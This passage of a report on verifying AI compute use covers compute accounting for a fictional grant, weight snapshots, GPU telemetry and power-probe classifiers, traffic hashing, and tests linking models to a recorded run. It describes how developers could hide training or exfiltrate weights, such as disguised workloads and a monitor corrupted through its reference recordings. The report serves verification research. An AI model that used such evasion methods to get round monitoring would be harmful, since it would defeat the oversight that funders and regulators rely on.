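A verifier who repeats 299 segments of job 4417 learns a good deal about the declared run but can't tell from this whether there was another. To rule out a second run in the grant's remaining hours, someone has to account for the whole grant. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. A data centre declares its large users and how much computing each did, and the verifier checks that the declaration is complete.

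The declared run leaves 32,600 of the fictional grant's 100,000 GPU-hours. At the same 40% of peak speed, these hours would be enough for

32,600 × 3,600 seconds × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.6 × 10²² operations,

about half as many as the declared run. The developer could use them to train a second model of 8 billion parameters on nearly a trillion tokens. It could also adapt existing models for customers. Fine-tuning a model of this size on a billion tokens takes about 34 GPU-hours, so the remainder would cover more than 900 such jobs.

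### Reading the remainder

A large remainder is not evidence of a breach, because real projects use a lot of computing that never contributes to the final model. Suppose the developer explains the 32,600 GPU-hours like this:

| Explanation | GPU-hours | What the workload log contains | What would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved but idle | 12,000 | Jobs that held the chips | Power or activity readings near idle |
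| Evaluation of checkpoints | 6,000 | Jobs named "eval" | Readings typical of inference |
| Short tests of settings | 9,600 | Many small jobs | A brief training record for each test |
| Failed starts and lost work | 5,000 | Jobs with error codes | Error messages, and restarts from known checkpoints |

The last two rows are the hardest to check because tests and failed runs also involve training. A hundred jobs labeled as small tests could be fine-tuning jobs for a paying customer, and a job that ended with an error could have saved a finished model first.

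Hardware failure rates help a little in checking the last row. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's figures for training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the fictional grant should have about two failures. With a checkpoint every 40 minutes, each failure destroys at most 340 GPU-hours of work, so hardware failures explain less than 700 of the row's 5,000 hours. The developer would have to attribute the rest to software mistakes, for which there is no comparable rate.

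The size of the remainder also depends on the assumption that the job ran at 40% of peak speed. At 50%, job 4417 could have included another 13,500 GPU-hours of work, and the log would still show one job of the expected length. The verifier can reduce this uncertainty by timing the segments it reruns. If a step takes 0.76 seconds instead of the expected 0.95, the developer must explain those 13,500 GPU-hours. But the rerun measures only the program that the developer declared, and a faster one might exist. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

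### Snapshots of the weights in memory

To check the tests and failed runs, a verifier needs to know which models were on the chips. Shavit proposed in 2023 that firmware on each chip should interrupt the work at random moments and copy the weights in the chip's memory to storage that the developer controls. The firmware would keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

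Inspectors later pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes of the model weights. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. If it can't, the verifier has found an undeclared run. In a large run, each chip may hold only part of the model, but even a part contains millions of numbers that no other run is likely to produce.

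The number of chips to inspect depends on how many of them the hidden run would occupy. In Shavit's formula,

- *H* is the number of operations above which a rule applies,
- *a* is the number of operations one chip performs per day,
- *T* is the length of the run in days,
- *C* is the number of chips the developer owns,
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day,
- *Tₘ* is the length of an inspection period in days, and
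- *p* is the desired probability of detection.

In each period, inspectors need to sample at least

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)] × (*Tₘ* ÷ *T*) chips, where *q* = [*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × (1 − e^(−*f* × *Tₘ*)).

Here *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and logged a snapshot of it. Snapshots from before the run passed *H* don't prove that it went on to do so, since the developer might have stopped first. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2*H*.

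One of Shavit's examples is a run the size of Chinchilla, a language model that took 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the run needs about 6,670 chip-days. For a developer with 1,000 chips, a run of 365 days, inspection periods of 30 days, 0.1 snapshots a day and 90% detection, the calculation is

share of the chips in the run: 6,670 ÷ (365 × 1,000) ≈ 0.0183

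chance that a chip logs a snapshot within 30 days: 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.950

*q* ≈ 0.0183 × 0.950 ≈ 0.0174

*s* ≈ [ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0174)] × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 10.8.

Inspectors would need to sample about 11 chips per period, or 132 a year, as in Shavit's table. (The caption gives *T* as 30 days, but the table's figures match a run of 365 days with 30-day periods.) The number of samples grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so a developer with 100,000 chips would face 13,300 inspections a year for a run of the same size.

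A public cluster has all its chips in one place, so the operator could collect every hash without sampling. The expected number of snapshots is then *f* times the number of chip-days. With *f* at 0.1 a day, a hidden run that used the whole remainder would take 1,358 chip-days and leave about 136 snapshots. A fine-tuning job of 34 GPU-hours takes 1.4 chip-days, so it would leave 0.14 snapshots on average and would leave none 87% of the time.

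Hourly snapshots would almost certainly catch such a job, but would also slow down honest training. When one chip pauses, the others in a synchronised run may have to wait for it. If each of 512 chips paused once an hour, there would be a pause every seven seconds on average.

The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so accepts that some chips must be exempt. On a public cluster that serves many sciences, a large share of the chips could be exempt. The operator could at least restrict AI grants to machines that run the logging firmware.

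### Telling training from idle time and inference

For hours that the developer describes as idle or as evaluation, the simpler question is whether the chips trained anything at all. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to answer it with nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings, taken once a second, don't expose the weights or data. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine types of GPU and used the results to train a classifier, which distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The classifier also worked on types of GPU absent from its training data, provided that nobody had disguised the work.

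They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. When training ran on several GPUs at once, the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it, even with disguises that were new to it. It did worst on disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, recognising between 43% and 87% of those when they were new to it.

False alarms would be a practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of work that wasn't training. The 6,000 GPU-hours of evaluation in the table contain 720,000 half-minute windows, so at that rate an honest developer would trigger about 22,000 alarms. A verifier should react only to alarms that persist or cluster in particular jobs.

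Whether the readings are trustworthy depends on who controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant, who controls only its own programs, from a hardware operator, who controls all the software and could falsify the readings. A developer on a public cluster is a tenant, so the operator can use the readings as evidence against the developer. But an outsider who distrusts the operator has no reason to accept the readings unless special hardware protects them.

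External probes avoid this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

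A further 680 recordings contained training under four kinds of disguise. When tested on a disguise that was new to it, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four kinds and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the optimizer updates the weights raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours could do less of it.

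Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it flags everything else. The test used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 running a small language model, with idle time and inference as the permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

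The monitor's weak point is its reference, the recordings of permitted work from which it learns. If the recordings leave out a permitted activity, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. A monitor that had no recordings of idle time was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. If somebody trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can later miss training without any sign that it is failing. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) to the 340 windows that the verifier used to set the alarm threshold was enough to make the monitor miss the hidden run that most resembled permitted work.

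Running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off would not have exposed the corrupted monitor, which still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The recordings should also span several days, since a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

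All the measurements with external probes come from single chips, and Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor. A more basic limit for a public cluster is that the chips are supposed to be training while job 4417 is running, so if the developer trained a second model within the same job, a classifier would correctly label the activity "training" throughout. The same applies to the tests and failed runs in the developer's explanation.

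### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation takes energy, so the total energy used should limit how much undeclared computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight this limit is. They divide the energy into three parts:

total = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead.

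The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values that the chip multiplies. An honest run could therefore have used a range of amounts, and hidden work can fit inside that range:

hidden operations ≤ (range for the declared work + range for the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

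The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On an A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the least energy a hidden operation used was 0.51 picojoules. The table gives the most hidden work a verifier could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the whole period at its peak speed for the declared format. Each row assumes the verifier also knows what is listed in the rows above.

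| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, declared operations and their number format | 1.16 |
| Energy of the declared work, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed warm, with the job's data in memory | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. It is an upper limit and may not be achievable in practice. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might have used.

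Job 4417 runs at 40% of peak speed. If its chips were A100s and the hidden work also used 16-bit arithmetic, the energy limit would be about 0.75 of capacity. Only 0.60 would fit into the free time anyway, so the meter would add nothing to what the verifier can work out from the chips' peak speed. Even the best figure in the table leaves a lot of room. Over the 132 hours of the job, 0.059 of the capacity of 512 H100s is

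0.059 × 67,584 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations,

or 15% of the declared run. That would be enough for about 300 fine-tuning jobs of a billion tokens each.

A public operator has an advantage here because it can usually set the clock speed. Without a known clock speed, the rerun in the second row achieves very little, and the figure stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no current way for an outside verifier to establish the clock speed, and the cluster they used for their measurements did not let users lock it.

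### Finding the rhythm of training

Meter readings can also reveal training by their pattern rather than their total. During a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of a whole data centre and presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

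The fictional run takes 0.95 seconds per step, which is within the searched range. However, the meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An operator that stores only one power reading per minute would have no usable data for this analysis.

The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day of readings, the method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a test on a small language model, the disguised training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a developer's 32,600 spare GPU-hours would do the work of fewer than 17,000.

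These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger it, and a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal. Shared clusters are also harder to check because other users are allowed to train too. The smallest runs tested made up 20% of the data centre's AI load, but the fictional developer's 512 chips would make up only about 10% of the load on a fully occupied cluster of 5,000. Metering the 64 machines assigned to the grant would work better. Those meters could quickly confirm or refute the claim that chips were idle for 12,000 GPU-hours. They might also pick up two rhythms when two models are training side by side, but nobody seems to have tested this.

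### Recording what enters and leaves

A secretly trained model is of limited use to a developer that can't move it out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Devices on the cables would hash everything that passes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the data centre would keep the data. The verifier would then pick hashes at random, and a secure facility would check whether the declared workloads explain the corresponding data. As with random segments of a run, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

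The devices must also stop people from smuggling information out in ways the hashes don't cover. They overwrite unused fields in the data packets and send the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can carry a message. Both sides contribute to any random numbers that are necessary. Glass splitters in the cables let each side observe what the other's equipment transmits, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

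Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They expect the biggest remaining leak to be through language models' answers, because a verifier who repeats the computation has to tolerate small differences in the results. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

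A cluster used only for training has no customers to answer, so this leak should be much smaller there. But its permitted traffic consists of very large files. The fictional developer has good reason to download its 200 checkpoints, which total 19.2 terabytes. The weights of a second model of the same size would take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Exporting them would increase the traffic by less than 0.1%, so measuring the volume would not reveal it. The verifier would have to match each exported file to a hash in the training record, and the developer would have to hand over the keys to any encrypted files.

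Traffic records also don't show a model being taken if the developer leaves the weights on the cluster's storage and collects them after the monitoring has ended. The operator should therefore list the files in the project's storage when the grant ends and delete any that the developer can't match to the record.

### Evidence from outside the chip or from attested hardware

Researchers disagree about whether verifiers should rely on measurements from outside the chips or on hardware that attests to its own activity. The case for outside evidence is strongest between rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya recommends giving much lower priority to AI chips that both sides could trust, because nobody has an accepted method for proving that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. Instead, simple devices on the network cables would collect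 the evidence, and each side would analyse samples of it on processors that it trusts. Gargiulo and Kulp argue on more practical grounds that an operator can forge a software reading without changing the computation, but would have to change the computation substantially to fool an external probe.

However, Baker and colleagues expect security features inside the chips to reveal the most about what the chips do, possibly with the smallest margins of error in the long run. The figures for power meters support this, since a meter alone can't rule out a hidden run larger than the declared one. Cankaya also argues, in a working paper, that knowing the total computing used for training isn't enough to tell whether a developer followed detailed rules, and asks for evidence that identifies each workload.

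Outside evidence still requires trust. Cankaya's system needs guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that nobody bypasses the devices, and Kimpson's monitor is useless if nobody supervised the reference recordings. The main advantage of outside evidence for existing clusters is that operators can add sensors to the chips they already have, whereas insecure chips may need replacing before anyone can rely on their attestations. It seems sensible to use sensors to check whether chips were busy when the log lists them as idle, and reruns or attested hashes to find out what they computed.

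### When the operator owns the meters

Most of this research assumes that the party under suspicion runs the data centre. On a public cluster, the developer can't start a job without the operator's scheduler and has no access to the meters or network switches. The operator could therefore prevent much of the problem by releasing GPU-hours only for jobs with a declared purpose and withdrawing the remaining hours once the declared run is complete. The grant could also require a short training record for every test above, say, 20 GPU-hours. The developer would then have to hide a second run inside a declared job, where timing, reruns and weight snapshots are the most useful checks.

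An operator that hides a job of its own, or one for a favoured customer, is harder to catch because it controls all the instruments. If it leaves job 4419 out of the log, a record from outside the operator's control could still expose the gap. The electricity supplier's meter is an obvious candidate. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 512 of them running for 60 hours would use as much as

512 × 0.7 kilowatts × 60 hours ≈ 21,500 kilowatt-hours,

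not counting the host machines and cooling. This should be noticeable if the log has those chips as idle. The operator could still claim that other jobs used more power than usual. To make such excuses harder to invent later, it could send hourly power readings for each group of machines to the same outside parties that hold the roots of its log.

None of this covers computing the developer has elsewhere. For example, the developer could download a checkpoint and continue the training on rented chips. Shavit considers the case in which several chip owners each contribute a small part of a shared run, and suggests monitoring them all as if they were a single owner, which is probably feasible only for the very largest runs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting a run split across several cloud providers depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. A public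 operator can check for training on its own cluster but can't make commercial providers do the same.

A funding body can ask the developer to declare its other computing resources, but the cluster's records won't show whether the answer is complete. They could show some transfers between those resources and the cluster. For example, if the developer imported a finished foreign model shortly before job 4417 started, the traffic record would show a transfer of roughly the model's size, and the funding body could ask what it was.

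A funding body can therefore verify only a claim that names the machines, the dates and the smallest run that the checks would probably have caught, which is narrower than the claim that the developer trained nothing else. If every chip logged weight snapshots at Shavit's rate of 0.1 a day and the operator collected all of them, a hidden run would have to use 30 chip-days, or 720 GPU-hours, before the chance of catching it reached 95%. With hourly snapshots, the chance would reach 95% after three GPU-hours.

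## Linking a model found later to the recorded run

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a model that seems very similar to the one from job 4417. The funding body wants to know whether it is the same model, a derivative (a model made from another by further training, compression, merging or imitation), or something unrelated. The cluster's records end when the developer downloads the final weights. To connect them to the company's model, a verifier has to establish one or more of these claims:

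| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| This file came out of job 4417 | A matching hash in the operator's log, plus a rerun or attestation of the job | The hash alone shows who registered the file, not what computed it |
| These weights descend from that file | A comparison of the weights, or a record of the later training | Two models with a common ancestor can look like parent and child |
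| This online service runs those weights | Attestation from the service's machines, or statistical tests of its replies | The service can switch models after the test |
| This model learned from that model's outputs | A watermark, or a comparison with models trained for the purpose | Shared training data can look like imitation |

### Identical and converted copies

A matching hash identifies an exact copy, but even converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes the hash. If the verifier knows which program did the conversion, it can convert the recorded checkpoint the same way and check whether the result exactly matches the found model. Otherwise it has to measure how similar the weights are, usually with cosine similarity. This treats each set of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to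 0 for most unrelated sets.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares models by sampling their weights. A copy of Mistral-7B, compressed to about 4 bits per weight, had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. At 4 bits or fewer, it can't distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, though it still identifies the original model.

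### A high score can mean very little

The accusation against Upstage relied on a 96.8% similarity between its model and the Chinese one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The figure was for LayerNorm parameters, which keep the values inside a network within a stable range. Upstage's chief executive replied that these parameters are similar in most language models and, as Digital Today reported, make up about 0.0004% of Upstage's model.

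The reply is sound because training software usually sets these parameters to 1 at the start, and they tend to stay positive. Two unrelated lists can therefore have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.2) score 0.996. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of models known to be unrelated.

Bin Adil and Aamir recount a stronger comparison, which an anonymous group published in July 2025. The group found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. The repository holding the analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could reproduce the result.

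### Weights after further training

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test of the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis were true.

The test relies on the arbitrary numbering of the units inside a layer. Since the order of the units doesn't affect the output, two independently trained models have no reason to number similar units alike. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's numbering. The verifier pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other and checks whether the numbers agree:

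| Unit in the first model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match in a fine-tuned copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Best match in an unrelated model | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With four units, the two numberings would agree perfectly by luck 1 time in 24. With the thousands of units in a real layer, the chance is negligible. The verifier uses the rank correlation between the two numberings as the test statistic and combines the p-values from all layers.

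Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One related model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in its parent's original training. In a separate experiment, the test did not falsely link two models that differed only in their starting weights and data order.

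A company could defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version relies on the two sets of weights that many language models use for each unit, which must be shuffled together to preserve the output. The verifier matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones. It also worked after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch to imitate evasion.

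Neither version can distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. If the developer openly started from a foreign model, any other fine-tune of that model would also test positive. The verifier can reduce this problem by subtracting the foreign model's weights from both the found model and the recorded one, then comparing what remains. Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in nearly unrelated ways.

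### Pruned and merged models

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing layers or units. The second version of the test can compare models of different sizes, and Zhu and colleagues used it to infer which layers Meta probably kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B. Adding layers can defeat simpler tools. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool correctly identified the parent of each of the 13 derivatives in its main benchmark and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, but it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a known derivative that its makers had expanded from 32 layers to 48.

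Merging combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, and the verifier can often recover the proportions. Suppose two weights are (0.50, 0.30) in the base, (0.52, 0.30) in model A, (0.50, 0.34) in model B and (0.512, 0.316) in the merged model. Subtracting the base gives

(0.012, 0.016) = 0.6 × (0.02, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0.04),

so the merged model is 60% A and 40% B. For a real merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still declined to certify this as a merge, because two of the parents were too similar and the merging method had added noise. The verifier also has to name the candidate parents. When the list left out the true parent of another model, the calculation gave a weight of 0.44 to a more distant ancestor.

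### A service that returns only text

If the company keeps its weights private, the verifier can compare the models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They count how often the possible parent and each control produce the same next token as the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The verifier must reject this hypothesis for every control.

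For example, suppose the service agrees with job 4417's model on 1,140 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0122,

where 0.34 is the average rate of agreement. The observed difference of 0.08 is about 6.5 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives. With more prompts, it found more derivatives but also matched more models that were merely similar. The test depends heavily on its controls, and with only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against companies that deliberately alter their models' outputs to avoid detection.

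These rates would also be worse in a broad search. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million repositories. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 145,000 of them if none was a derivative. A funding body that searches the whole site therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that tests a single suspected model.

### Traces of the recorded data order

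The training record allows a more specific test, because a model's slightly better memory of recent texts partly survives later training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, named their test after palimpsests, parchments that show traces of earlier writing. For a sample of training texts, they calculate

statistic = rank correlation between (log-probability the suspect gives each text) and (the text's position in the training order).

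The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the recorded run. If the developer shuffled its data, the probabilities an independent model gives to the texts should not correlate beyond chance with their order in the run, even if it learned from the same texts. A model derived from the run should give slightly higher probabilities to texts that appeared late in it.

The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the verifier needs many texts. With a correlation of 0.01 and 500,000 texts, the result is about

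0.01 × √500,000 ≈ 7.1 standard errors from zero,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻¹². At 64 tokens per text, this takes 32 million tokens of queries. Subtracting the log-probabilities given by a model known to be independent can reduce the number of queries about tenfold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and got a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results on one family of models came from fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that weakened detection had also damaged the models. In another test, traces of the first pass through the data remained after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, though finding them took 256 million tokens of queries. The test also works when the service doesn't provide probabilities, because the verifier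 can estimate them from its replies.

The operator's log makes this evidence much stronger, because the p-value is valid only if nobody chose the data order to fit the suspect model. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect, sort some texts by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as an old training order. Deriving the order from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, limits this but doesn't prevent it. Their rule still lets the developer choose a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion orders. A developer who tried them all would find one with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by luck alone. If the operator stored the seed before job 4417 started, and the suspect appeared later, nobody could have chosen the order to fit it.

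Unlike the weight comparison, the test can also show which model came first. If the company's model were the parent, it would contain no trace of the data order used in job 4417. If the company has its own data order, the verifier can also run the test in the other direction.

Records can also be wrong by accident. According to its documentation, the widely used research model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong traces in the model of the data order from the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

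Linking a model to already published text, such as social media posts, is harder because the verifier can't choose the prompts. Searching for phrases shared with particular training batches took at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another method retrains the last part of the run several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model predicts the text unusually well. On tiny models this needed only 320 tokens, but it stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. For the fictional run, each retraining of the last 1% would take about 674 GPU-hours.

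### Models that imitate outputs

A company can also train its own model on the answers of the model from job 4417, which is called distillation. Comparing weights can't reveal this, because the new model may start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent by definition.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead train two sets of comparison models, one on the original model's written-out reasoning and one only on reference answers. They measure how well each set predicts the original's reasoning and check which set the suspect resembles. In a preliminary study that covered only one original model and one type of suspect, the test detected every imitator at a false alarm rate of 2%.

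A developer can prepare for such a dispute by adding a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to maths problems, and the watermark remained clearly detectable in the smaller model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test that needs nothing but text from the suspect model, about a million tokens. Watermarks are of little use if the developer publishes the weights, because an imitator can then run the model without the watermark.

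Independent models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used a fingerprint that compares models in terms of tokens, and found an average similarity of 0.48 between independent models trained on identical data, but only 0.39 between fine-tunes of the same base model. In national programmes like South Korea's, the government supplies datasets to several teams, so similar answers from two of the models may mean only that both teams used those datasets.

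The tests compare as follows:

| Test | What a positive result rejects | Access to the suspect | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Independent random starts | Weights | 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs found |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Agreement no higher than with the controls | Text replies | More than 600 models | 80% to 90% of derivatives found, 5% to 10% of matches wrong |
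| Data order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Independence from the recorded run | Probabilities, or estimates from replies | More than 40 fine-tunes | p-value at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases |
| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | Training without the original's outputs | Probabilities | One original model | All imitators found at a 2% false alarm rate |

### Proving that a model did not come from the run

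Sometimes a developer needs to prove the opposite. For example, it may sell a model commercially and say that it trained this model privately, so that the grant's ban on commercial use doesn't apply. A failed match is weak support for this. The hash would differ after any change, and each statistical test misses some derivatives. Suppose a verifier initially considers both explanations equally likely, and uses a test that misses 15% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of other models. After a negative result, the probability that the model is a derivative is still

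0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.95) ≈ 14%.

Even this assumes that nobody tried to evade the test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a list of possible ancestors and includes all the true ones with a chosen probability. This is closer to what the developer needs, but the guarantee can cover only the models the verifier included as candidates.

If an outside party recorded the hash of the commercial model before job 4417 started, the model can't have come from that job. Otherwise the developer needs to show that the model came from elsewhere, with an unbroken training record from random weights to the commercial model. Upstage answered its accuser with this kind of evidence. The verifier would have to check the developer's record as carefully as the public one, and might have no independent operator's log to compare it with. A sound record would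 show that the commercial model's weights weren't derived from the publicly funded model's, but the private training data could still include that model's answers.

### How much the public run contributed

Developers who build on an existing base model often do most of the training themselves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi, and that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said the use was authorised. Cursor says its own additional training made up 85% of the computing for the next version, Composer 2.5.

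If job 4417 supplied the other 15% of some commercial model, the total would be

9.6 × 10²² ÷ 0.15 = 6.4 × 10²³ operations,

of which 5.44 × 10²³ took place elsewhere. The public records support only the 9.6 × 10²². The rest depends on what the developer says about its private training, and a developer that wants to make the public contribution look small can count failed experiments in the total. Lineage tests don't solve this, since they show whether one model descends from another but not how much computing went into each stage. The proportions recovered from a merge are shares of the weights, which is a different quantity.

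The share of computing is also a poor measure of how much the public run contributed to the final model. The base model may supply most of the general knowledge even if training it took only 15% of the operations. A funding body that wants its conditions to cover later versions would do better to apply them to any model that starts from the funded weights. This avoids arguments about percentages, and verifiers can test whether a model started from those weights. The grant would have to cover imitation separately, because a model can be trained to imitate another without starting from its weights.

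### Evidence that still works years later

*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Upstage was still in the Korean contest after the August cut, so someone could still raise new questions about its models. A record kept for years is useful only if people can still establish who has held it, open it and run the tests.

Each time the files change hands, the new holder should recompute the hashes and sign a dated note. The verifier should also save the suspect model's published weights, or the service's replies, as soon as it finds them and send a hash of them to an outside party, because the company could replace the model the next day.

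If a signing key leaks, entries in a witnessed log can still expose backdated signatures, as they do for attestations. If the developer loses the key to its encrypted checkpoints, nobody can read them. To guard against this, the developer could split the key among five organisations in advance, so that any three can restore it.

File formats already cause problems. Bin Adil and Aamir had to leave out 4 of 41 foundation models because their makers had published weights only in an older format. They also found that a common conversion program changes the order of some weights, so an honest copy would not line up with its parent unless the verifier reversed the change. The record should therefore include a plain description of the format and a copy of every conversion program.

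Reproducing the data order can be just as difficult. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping to reconstruct the training data of the OLMo models, even though those models are unusually open. A developer can make this much easier by saving a random sample when the run ends. One million texts of 64 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, take up

1,000,000 × 64 × 4 = 256 megabytes,

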